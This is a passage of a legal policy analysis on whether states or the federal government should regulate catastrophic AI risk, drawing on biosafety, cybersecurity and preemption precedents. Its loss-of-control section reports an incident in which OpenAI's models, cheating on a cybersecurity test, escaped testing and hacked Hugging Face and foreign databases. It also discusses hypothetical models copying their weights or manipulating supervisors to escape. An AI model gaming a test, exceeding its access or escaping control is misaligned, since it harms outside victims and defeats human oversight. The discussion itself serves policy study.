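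This history closely resembles the current dispute over AI. A local government acted on an uncertain danger while Congress debated preemption, and the local rule survived because Congress did nothing. The city did not need to develop its own science because it started from federal guidelines, which it made binding on everyone. A later version of the ordinance, published in the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance Cambridge MA* (2022), automatically adopts federal changes to certain definitions unless the city's health commissioner acts within 60 days.

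Biotechnology boomed in Cambridge after the ordinance passed. Cambridge Day credits the ordinance with leading to the boom, though companies had other reasons to settle near Harvard and MIT. But the moratorium showed the limits of local control. The biologist Tom Maniatis moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor, New York, because of the controversy. If the work had been as dangerous as its critics feared, Cambridge would only have moved the danger elsewhere.

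### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Regulating companies that make synthetic DNA resembles regulating AI models more than inspecting a laboratory does, because these companies ship to customers around the country. A buyer can email a genetic sequence to a supplier and receive the DNA by post. Researchers use this DNA to develop vaccines, but someone could also try to assemble a dangerous virus from it. Even if an AI model helped a novice with the design and laboratory work, screening DNA orders might prevent an attack by denying the person the material.

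California made screening for synthetic DNA and RNA mandatory on September 30, 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), covers companies that make synthetic DNA or RNA in the state or sell it to customers there. It also covers makers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that produce DNA in a customer's laboratory. These companies must follow a 2024 federal screening framework and say publicly that they do. They must check orders for dangerous sequences and verify that suspicious customers are legitimate. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $5,000 a day.

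The federal framework was written as a condition of research funding, and its provisions for suppliers are mostly recommendations. California's law makes each recommendation a requirement, much as Cambridge had done with the NIH guidelines.

Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier screening bill in 2021, partly because he doubted the wisdom of "a patchwork of state and federal regulations on biosecurity", as quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026). The new law reduces that problem by using a federal standard. The committee received no timely opposition to the bill, and Anthropic supported it. The committee's analysts thought the bill would probably satisfy the dormant Commerce Clause because it treated companies from every state alike and its burdens did not seem excessive.

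On November 5, however, the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA only from certified suppliers, who must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) through a federally verified screening system. California's law keeps the 2024 version until the Legislature changes it, with a minimum length of 200 nucleotides that drops to 50 in October 2027. A company can probably obey both by following the stricter rule on each point, but California has left companies with a second set of rules that federal officials no longer maintain.

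The new federal policy still does not cover private buyers who take no federal money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the nonprofit that published the analysis, wants Congress to extend screening to all suppliers. So do the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, who signed an open letter described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

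Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 that would do this. The U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Commerce Department write binding rules and let courts fine companies up to $750,000 for a violation. As introduced, it expressly replaces voluntary federal guidance but does not mention state law, so California's rules would probably survive except where they conflicted with the federal ones.

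In March 2026, the New York Assembly passed a gene synthesis screening bill by Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor (PRIA's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers* (2026)). The companion bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9279A* (2026), would leave the details to the state health department, so New York's rules could differ from California's.

A national rule would work better than any of these state laws, because a criminal in Los Angeles could ask an accomplice in Nevada to place the order. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American requirements could spread screening abroad, since foreign suppliers want to sell in the US. California can use its own market in a similar way, though the effect would be weaker.

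### Weapons crimes and *Bond*

States also punish people who make or use weapons of mass destruction. The California statute that covers nuclear and radiological weapons also makes it a crime to possess biological or chemical ones without lawful authority. New York has similar laws, and federal law covers much of the same conduct.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) concerned how far the federal chemical weapons law extends. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her close friend. Over several months, she spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend noticed most of them and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law, which carries out the international treaty against chemical weapons and defines such weapons very broadly.

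All nine justices agreed that Bond's conviction could not stand. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six of them that courts will not read a federal statute to cover an ordinary local crime unless Congress has clearly said so. The statute's wording seemed to cover any misuse of a toxic chemical, but the Court refused to treat a household poisoning as chemical warfare. The other three justices thought the statute did cover Bond but was unconstitutional as applied to her.

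*Bond* shows that calling something a weapon, or signing a treaty about it, does not by itself make it a purely federal subject. But it supports state laws on catastrophic AI risk less than state laws on ordinary crime, because Roberts wrote that states have not traditionally had the main responsibility for terrorism and acts that could cause mass suffering, which are the harms SB 53 addresses. That does not make the responsibility exclusively federal, and the opinion did not cast doubt on state terrorism laws.

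### New York's rules for bank computers

Cyberattacks often come from abroad, and the federal government leads in tracking foreign hackers. But states set many of the cybersecurity rules that American companies follow. In 2017, New York's Department of Financial Services began enforcing a detailed regulation, known as Part 500, which covers banks, insurers and other companies licensed under the state's financial laws.

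A covered company must assess its risks, put a qualified person in charge of security, test its defenses and, in most cases, require more than a password for access. It must report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Senior executives must certify each year that the company has complied or admit that it has not. In January 2025 PayPal agreed to pay $2 million after security failures exposed customers' Social Security numbers.

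A national insurer cannot easily secure only the part of its network that serves New York, so the state's cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, affects computers and customers in other states. This weakens the claim that states may never set rules that companies must follow nationwide. But New York's authority rests on its right to license financial companies, and federal law lets states protect financial data more strictly than it does. No comparable federal statute provides for state regulation of frontier AI.

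State laws on data breaches also affect companies nationwide. California passed the first in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one. These laws require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal information. They differ on what counts as personal information and how quickly a company must send notice, so a large breach can require lawyers to check fifty statutes. Companies complain about the cost and have for years asked for a single federal law, but Congress has not passed one.

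Congress has done more for critical infrastructure, such as power plants and hospitals. A 2022 law will require many operators to report major cyber incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours once the agency issues a final rule, but CISA missed its October 2025 deadline. The law does not expressly prevent states from requiring their own reports, but it bars them from penalizing a company using information that came only from its federal report.

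The federal government's lead role in cybersecurity has practical limits as well as legal ones, because federal officials depend on state inspectors. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected public water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority. A federal appeals court paused the policy, and the agency withdrew it.

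### The 2025 preparedness order

President Trump has asked states to take more responsibility for some of these dangers. In March 2025 he signed *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, an executive order covering disasters and cyberattacks. It says that preparedness is "most effectively owned and managed at the State, local, and even individual levels", with federal support, and that state and local investment in infrastructure will improve national security.

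The order counts against the view that national security excludes the states. The administration could reply that preparing for an attack is different from regulating the technology behind it. For example, a state that buys backup generators for its hospitals does not change anyone's AI model. The order also concerns policy and spending, and it gives states no new power over private companies.

The distinction is reasonable, but an emergency agency preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks would benefit from knowing what the newest models can do and how they have failed. California and Illinois send their AI incident reports to their emergency agencies for reasons like this. Blocking those reports would give states less warning of an attack, though they would still be responsible for dealing with its consequences.

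Federal support has also shrunk. In September 2025 CISA stopped funding a center that had long shared warnings about cyber threats with state and local governments. States could pay for the service themselves, but small towns would struggle to afford it.

### A rail ban and a chemical-plant law

The best evidence against state authority comes from a restriction on rail shipments in Washington, D.C. In January 2005, a rail accident in South Carolina released chlorine gas and killed nine people. CSX, a large railroad, owned tracks within blocks of the US Capitol, and local officials feared that terrorists would attack a tank car there. In February, the D.C. Council banned rail shipments of the most dangerous chemicals and explosives within 2.2 miles of the Capitol unless the shipper had a permit.

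In *CSX Transportation v. Williams* (2005), a federal appeals court concluded that the ban was probably preempted. A federal statute requires rail safety and security rules to be nationally uniform as far as practicable, but lets states regulate a subject until a federal rule covers it. The court held that a Transportation Department rule requiring companies that move hazardous materials to write security plans already covered the subject. The statute allows stricter rules for some local hazards, but the judges thought this ban would burden interstate commerce too much, especially if other cities copied it.

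The ruling should worry supporters of stronger state AI laws because a modest federal rule, a duty to write a security plan, displaced a ban on shipments. If Congress used similar language for AI, a federal duty to write a safety framework might displace a state ban on releasing dangerous models. But the case does not support exclusive federal authority where no federal rule exists, because the rail statute let states act until there was one.

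For chemical plants, Congress instead let states set stricter security rules than the federal government's. In 2006 it authorized the Department of Homeland Security to require high-risk plants to protect themselves against terrorists. The department suggested that its rules might override state ones, which alarmed officials in New Jersey, a state with many chemical plants and its own security requirements. In 2007 Congress provided that stricter state rules would stand unless they actually conflicted with federal law.

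That choice proved valuable in July 2023, when Congress let the federal program expire. Federal inspectors lost their authority to enforce the security rules, while state requirements remained. If the federal law had replaced all state rules, plants might have had no binding security requirements of this kind until legislators passed new ones. A federal AI law with an expiration date could create the same gap unless it let state rules take effect again when it expired.

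Both laws addressed the danger of terrorists releasing poisonous chemicals. Congress treated trains and chemical plants differently partly because a train crosses many states on one journey. A stricter rule for a plant in New Jersey mostly affects that plant, but if Washington, D.C., bars chlorine shipments from its tracks, the tank cars have to travel through another city.

### How a nationwide model differs

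States' authority over laboratories and chemical plants is easy to defend because these facilities have fixed locations. State inspectors can visit them, and people nearby face much of the danger. A frontier model is not tied to one place in this way, and the victims of an attack may live anywhere.

Part 500 and the DNA law show that states also regulate companies with customers across the country. Some of these rules are easier to confine to one state than AI rules would be. A DNA supplier knows where it is sending a package, so it could apply California's checks only to orders from California. An AI developer, however, would be unlikely to train a separate model for California.

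SB 53 is more like Part 500 than the rail ban, because it leaves the product on the market. A state order blocking a model would be much closer to the rail ban, because it could keep the product from customers in states that wanted it. But the rail ban protected Washington by sending the danger elsewhere, whereas delaying the release of a dangerous model could make people in every state safer.

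## Is loss of control a national-security matter or a product harm?

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user, and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Unlike a terrorist attack on a chlorine tank car, the resulting disaster may happen without anyone intending harm. Some experts consider loss of control a threat to national security, while others see it as a defective product or a badly run test, which state law has dealt with for generations.

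It can take days to find out what kind of event has happened. Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026, that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its own models were responsible. The models had been trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the local police before it knew OpenAI's models were responsible.

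### Why the label matters

If foreign spies had attacked Hugging Face, the FBI and the intelligence agencies would have led the response and classified much of the evidence. If a careless test caused the attack, a state attorney general can investigate the company that ran it, and the victims can sue.

Secrecy can make carelessness impossible to prove. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its accident report. The report, declassified decades later, described poor maintenance but gave no details of the secret equipment. A developer's customers could face the same problem if a federal agency classified safety test results.

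The label also affects insurance, because many policies exclude acts of war. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court refused to apply such an exclusion to a cyberattack on the drug company Merck, although the US government had blamed the Russian military. Insurers have since written exclusions for government-backed attacks. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a victim may have to notify people before it knows whether the intruder was a criminal, a government or a laboratory running a test.

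Calling loss of control a national-security matter would not by itself bar states from regulating it, but a judge is more likely to see a law about unsafe products, rather than one about national security, as within the states' traditional responsibilities.

### What counts as loss of control

In the text published by AGORA, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes large-scale harm from a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The statute does not define "evading", but the word suggests getting around some restraint, so it may not cover an agent that wipes a database because of a badly worded instruction.

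Loss of control has other definitions. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes it as an AI escaping its creators' control and gathering resources on its own to copy itself and amass power. The paper summarizes the European Union's AI code as covering situations in which people cannot reliably direct a model or shut it down. The July incident fits the European description better because OpenAI's agents were pursuing a higher test score, not power.

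State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Alex Bores said on X that the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in.

### The security view

The federal government has treated loss of control as a security risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI listed "evasion of human control or oversight" among the abilities that could make a model a serious risk to security. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law for meeting military and emergency needs, to make developers report on their most powerful models. In October 2024 Biden told the federal AI testing body to check whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", as part of its work on national-security threats. The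 2023 order is no longer in force, but it shows that treating loss of control as a security risk can let the government demand information without a new act of Congress.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what would happen if the federal government took direct control of the most advanced AI development, but does not argue that it should. She warns that losing control of an AI more powerful than its makers would be irreversible. Even before its training was complete, a model could escape by copying its weights off the company's computers or manipulating the people who supervise it. If she is right, officials cannot wait until a product reaches customers to see how it fails.

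The harm could also cross borders immediately. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company's agents gained access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. A government that found an American AI in its health databases might suspect US espionage. The State Department could explain what had happened and offer help, but California has no authority to speak for the United States.

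Foreign rivalry makes the danger harder for a US state to reduce. California can require a company to build a stronger testing environment, but it cannot promise China that American companies will slow down if Chinese ones do. In 2024, a federal advisory commission on China urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, which would have had the government competing to build AI while also regulating it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants any such project to keep the option of stopping, because an uncontrolled AI would be dangerous whichever country built it.

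Security measures aimed at outsiders can also miss this danger, because restricting who may use a model does not make the company's own tests safer. According to Lawfare, one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose release OpenAI had delayed at the government's request.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain that China's national emergency plan groups AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases. On that view, loss of control is a disaster to prepare for, whether or not an enemy is involved. In the United States, governors and state emergency agencies are responsible for much of the disaster preparation.

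### The product view

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. He said the company had "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight or safety procedures", as quoted in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). In his complaint, he dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

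No court has tested these claims yet. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a challenge that every major lab has identified. Even if that is true, it may not be a good defense. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, even though most other tugs lacked them too.

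But if containment is a problem for the whole industry, a judgment against one company may not solve it. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the companies' strongest unreleased models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Negligence usually depends on whether a company took reasonable care. If no available precaution is good enough, a court might have to decide whether building the model at all was reasonable.

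Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in state court on November 12 to stop them from developing or deploying new models, which the groups call "unsafe products" (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Such an order would affect the military and competition with China even if the judge considered only product safety.

State officials from both parties have used consumer-protection law against OpenAI. In August, Iowa's Republican attorney general, Brenna Bird, led 15 attorneys general who told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the break-in and said the company might have violated that law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Treating loss of control as a product harm does not exclude the federal government, either. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing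 cybersecurity incident notices* reported that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its own investigation at about the time Bonta issued a subpoena.

Criminal law fits this kind of incident less well. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, and no one at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, as Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes. A negligence claim avoids that problem because it depends on what the company should have foreseen, and as more escapes are reported, it becomes harder for a company to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

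"Product" is still an imprecise word for the July break-in, which was more like an accident at a chemical company's laboratory. Strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, normally applies to things a company has sold or otherwise put on the market. OpenAI was testing internal research models. Bonta's suit instead relies on California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general pleaded strict liability in a June suit, but that case concerns the public version of ChatGPT (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)).

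The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue a developer over a defective design or a failure to warn. The bill would let states give people stronger protection. Congress can therefore treat AI as a product and create a national rule without excluding the states.

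Product regulation also depends on learning from minor failures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) studied consumer products among other precedents and recommended a system for reporting harm from AI after its release. It suggested that existing agencies might be able to deal with some of the dangers these reports revealed without new powers over AI. SB 53 falls short of that model because most of its reporting categories require a death or an injury.

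### When the damage exceeds a company's assets

A lawsuit can compensate victims only if the company can pay. In 2018 a power line owned by Pacific Gas and Electric started a wildfire that killed 85 people in California. The company filed for bankruptcy and later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. State law was able to deal with a mass-casualty failure by a private firm, but the trust for victims of this and other fires has paid only about 70 percent of the value of their approved claims.

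Bankruptcy limits what a company can lose, so beyond a certain point a bigger potential judgment stops deterring it. An AI disaster could cause damage far beyond that point, and AI developers have no shared fund for accidents like the one nuclear operators have.

In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, law professor Gabriel Weil proposed letting courts award punitive damages when a model causes modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The damages would reflect the larger risk the company took. He would also require liability insurance and hold companies liable for harm from some AI development even if they were careful, as the law does for blasting. The Hugging Face incident is close to the kind of near miss he had in mind.

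Courts would have to change existing law to do this. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If Hugging Face's losses were small, that limit would keep the award far below the cost of a disaster. A legislature could avoid the problem by requiring insurance or charging developers a fee based on risk.

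### A hospital's deleted records

Suppose a hospital in Ohio uses an AI agent to remove duplicate patient records. The agent deletes the originals and the backups, and a patient dies after receiving a drug they were allergic to.

Product harm describes this case well. The patient's family could sue the hospital and the developer in an Ohio court, where the parties would argue about who gave the agent access to the backups and whether the developer had warned of the danger. The hospital's claim might depend more on its contract, which could cap what the developer owes. The AI LEAD Act would restrict such terms.

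Federal health officials might investigate how the hospital protected its data, but the military would have no role. Secrecy would make matters worse, because other hospitals using the same agent would need a quick warning. If the agent ran on a frontier model, the developer might have to report the death to California. The developer could argue that the agent had used only the access the hospital gave it, so no one had lost control of the model.

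### A model that copies itself

Suppose a model being trained in San Francisco copies its weights to servers in Nevada, Singapore and Brazil. No one is hurt, and the copies do nothing obvious at first.

Tort law would help little here because it mostly compensates people for harm that has already happened. A company whose server held a copy of the model might sue, but in 2003 California's Supreme Court held that unwanted use of a computer system is not a trespass unless it damages or impairs the system. The developer would probably have to report the incident to California only if the model had deceived the developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

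The federal government could do much more. In April 2021 the FBI got a judge's permission to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of American computers without first asking the owners. It might get similar permission to remove copies of a model from computers in Nevada, where California's police have no authority. Removing copies abroad would require help from foreign governments, and officials would need to find those copies before a hostile government did.

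The national-security label therefore fits the response to the escape better. But the copies escaped because a private company in California failed to contain a model, and a state rule on containment might have prevented that. The case supports giving the federal government power to search for the copies, but it offers little reason to bar California from setting such a rule.

### A power failure across several states

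Suppose instead that an agent escapes from a test and shuts down part of the western power grid. Hospitals lose power, more than 50 people die, and the damage exceeds $1 billion.

A federal statute lets the president declare a grid security emergency, after which the energy secretary can order power companies to take protective measures. For a computer-based threat, the statute requires "a malicious act using electronic communication". If no person meant any harm, government lawyers would have to argue that the AI agent's own conduct was malicious. Even without a grid security emergency, the secretary could order power plants to run under another statute, which covers a wider range of emergencies. Congress could remove the doubt by amending the first statute to cover attacks by AI systems, whether or not anyone intended harm.

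Many victims would not be able to recover their losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not sue for negligence over lost income alone. By the same reasoning, a restaurant that closed during the blackout might get nothing, but the family of someone who died could sue.

In 2003 a software fault at an Ohio utility helped cause a power failure that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress responded two years later by making reliability standards for the grid mandatory. It could regulate these failures by private companies in an interstate system without calling them a military threat.

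### Preventing an escape and responding to one

One government can regulate the causes of an incident while another responds to it. California could require developers to monitor their tests, while the FBI and the armed forces dealt with any AI system that escaped. Responsibility for wildfires is already divided somewhat like this. California regulates how utilities maintain many of their power lines, and the federal government sends help when a fire grows too large for the state to handle.

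Dividing responsibility between the federal government and the states is harder in practice. Federal officials would respond faster if they already knew how earlier escapes had happened, but a state attorney general may learn this through a confidential investigation. The two governments' demands could also conflict. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all materials from the July incident, while a federal team dealing with a dangerous model might want to destroy every copy. They could agree to keep one copy offline as evidence. If they didn't, a valid federal order would prevail.

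State orders that stop a company from training models are much harder to fit into this arrangement. A rule about monitoring leaves the federal government free to decide how fast the country should develop AI, but a judge in San Francisco who granted the nonprofits' request would be making much of that decision. The same judge could order OpenAI to isolate its test computers and fix its monitoring with much less conflict.

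## What Washington has done about these risks, and what its silence means

No federal statute imposes the duties at the center of this dispute, which would require AI developers to test models for catastrophic risk, publish a safety plan or hold back a dangerous release. Supporters of state AI laws therefore often argue that Congress has left the risk unregulated. But the executive branch has done a good deal, mostly by asking companies to cooperate, so opponents can argue that Washington has chosen a voluntary approach that states may not replace with a mandatory one. Whether a court would agree depends on who made that choice and under what authority.

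### Federal measures as of December 2026

Few of the federal government's measures on frontier AI bind developers, and most of the binding ones apply to federal agencies and their suppliers.

| Measure | Binding or voluntary | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal laws on hacking, fraud and weapons | Binding on everyone | Punish people who misuse a model |
| AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary | Advises organizations on managing AI risks |
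| CAISI testing agreements (since August 2024) | Voluntary | Let federal experts test models before and after release |
| Defense act for 2026 (December 2025) | Binding on the Pentagon and, through contracts, its suppliers | Security standards for military AI; a committee on more advanced AI |
| Agreements with eight AI companies (May 2026) | Binding only on the parties, as far as their terms go | Put AI on classified military networks |
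| Executive Order 14409 (June 2, 2026) | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers | Early federal access to models; cyber defense |
| Framework under that order | Voluntary and unpublished | Sets the terms of early access |
| Export letter to Anthropic (June 12, 2026) | Binding until Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 | Restricted foreigners' access to two models |
| White House Accord (September 29, 2026) | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |

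CAISI signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements let CAISI staff examine major new models before and after release. A developer can refuse to sign, and CAISI cannot order a company to fix a danger its tests reveal.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists the military agreements as achievements. They concern how the armed forces get access to AI, not whether the same companies' public models are safe.

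Congress has legislated on advanced AI in its annual defense bill, but mainly on the military's own use. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set security standards for the AI it buys and to create a committee to study systems more capable than today's. It does not require developers in general to address catastrophic risk. In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress left it out of the defense act. The bill for 2027 had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October 2026 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

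### The June order and its unpublished framework

President Trump's June order asks agencies to design a system through which developers can give the government early access to their most capable models. The order's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), describes access up to 30 days before a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. People often describe this as access up to 30 days before release, but the public might get the model later than those partners do.

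The early-access system is mainly about hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers, using a classified process that measures their "advanced cyber capabilities". If a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking, it could fall outside the system.

Federal agencies have firmer duties. The order gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 30 days to issue binding instructions on defending civilian government computers. The agency also had to help states, rural hospitals and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws, though companies could choose whether to join.

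Trump had canceled a different version of the order more than a week earlier, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Bullock writes that senior officials had even considered mandatory licensing modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's drug approvals.

The framework for early access was due by August 1. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked Trump on September 9 to publish it. While the framework stays secret, a state legislature cannot tell whether federal testing already covers a danger it is thinking of regulating.

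### The September accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more dangers than the June order. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's terms. Developers should monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks during training and deployment, and ensure the models do not break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check these controls, an independent auditor should assess them, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the work. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord.

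The companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

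These audits could start a year before the ones Illinois will require from 2028. But Illinois makes the company publish a summary and can penalize it for failing to, whereas a company that misses a date under the accord faces no penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, Mascellino reported. When the White House announced the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

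Federal policy may still change. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Gold (2026) writes in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that in October the White House's task force commissioned the president's science advisers to report on cyber, biological and model-control risks. The task force has 120 days to answer its questions, which would put the deadline in mid-February 2027.

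### Propeller guards and borrowed Social Security numbers

Jeanne Sprietsma died in 1995 after she fell from a motorboat and the propeller struck her. Her husband sued the engine's manufacturer, Mercury Marine, under Illinois law, arguing that the engine should have had a propeller guard. The Coast Guard could require such guards, but in 1990, after its advisers had studied the question, it decided not to.

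In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously let the lawsuit continue. The Court said it was "quite wrong" to treat the Coast Guard's decision not to require guards as equivalent to a rule forbidding states from requiring them. The Coast Guard had found too little evidence to require guards on every boat, but it had not found that boats should go without them. The federal government also told the Court that it had not meant to displace state law.

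*Sprietsma* is a strong precedent for the states, because the Coast Guard had studied the specific safety device and had legal authority over it. No federal agency has comparable authority over frontier models. But the case concerned a claim for damages, and a court might be stricter with a state regulation. The boating statute also expressly preserved such claims, while Congress has written nothing either way about state AI laws.

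*Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) concerned federal enforcement priorities. Kansas had convicted three men of using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms. The men, who were not authorized to work in the United States, argued that federal immigration law left such cases to federal officials, who might prefer not to prosecute. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers".

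An administration's preference for light regulation is therefore not enough to displace SB 53. Alito's reasoning depends on what counts as law, so it should not matter that, as a challenger could point out, the federal government supported Kansas in that case while the current administration opposes many state AI laws.

### When a decision not to regulate can displace state law

A federal decision against regulation can sometimes preempt state law. The Supreme Court explained in 1983 that if federal authorities decide an area is "best left unregulated", that decision can have as much force as a rule. But it is difficult to tell such a decision apart from ordinary inaction.

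In a 1947 labor case, for example, the National Labor Relations Board had authority over the steel companies involved and had a policy of not approving bargaining units for foremen. New York's labor board approved one anyway. The Supreme Court ruled against New York because the federal board's refusal was a considered judgment under a statute that put the federal board in charge.

A federal rule that gives companies options can also preempt state law if preserving those options was one of the rule's goals. In the 1980s, the Transportation Department required automatic protection for passengers in some new cars but deliberately let manufacturers use a mix of airbags and other systems. In 2000, the Supreme Court held 5–4 that an injured driver could not sue Honda for leaving out an airbag, because the lawsuit would have undermined that mix. In 2011, the Court let a family sue Mazda over a lap-only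 seat belt, which federal rules had allowed mainly because better belts did not seem worth the cost. The Court reasoned that if every such judgment about cost preempted state law, every federal minimum would become a maximum.

Whether a lack of federal regulation blocks state rules depends largely on the surrounding statute, as two Supreme Court cases on oil and gas show. After federal control of oil prices ended in 1981, Puerto Rico limited what oil companies could earn there. The companies argued that Congress had chosen a free market. The Court unanimously rejected this argument in 1988 because there is "no federal pre-emption *in vacuo*" (in a vacuum). But two years earlier, it had struck down a Mississippi rule on natural gas purchases. Congress had lifted only some price controls on gas, and the rule interfered with the detailed federal system it kept for the rest.

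Frontier AI is closer to the oil case, because there is no federal system of safety rules for a state law to disrupt. Bullock similarly doubts that existing federal regulations preempt the main state AI laws, and notes that if the regulations did, affected companies could have sued already.

The agency must also have the power to regulate. In December 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted to repeal its rules against internet providers blocking or slowing websites, and declared that states could not adopt their own. A federal appeals court threw out that declaration in 2019 because the FCC had given up its own authority to impose such rules. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit let California enforce its own version. If the FCC tried to displace SB 53 under Trump's December 2025 order, it would face the same problem unless its statutes gave it authority over AI developers.

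The June order comes closest to a federal decision against licensing. One clause provides that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If California required a license to release a model, a developer could cite that clause as federal policy. But the clause only limits how officials may interpret the order, and it does not mention states. The order identifies no particular statute that gives the president power over releases. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government or any other person, so it is a poor defense against a state lawsuit.

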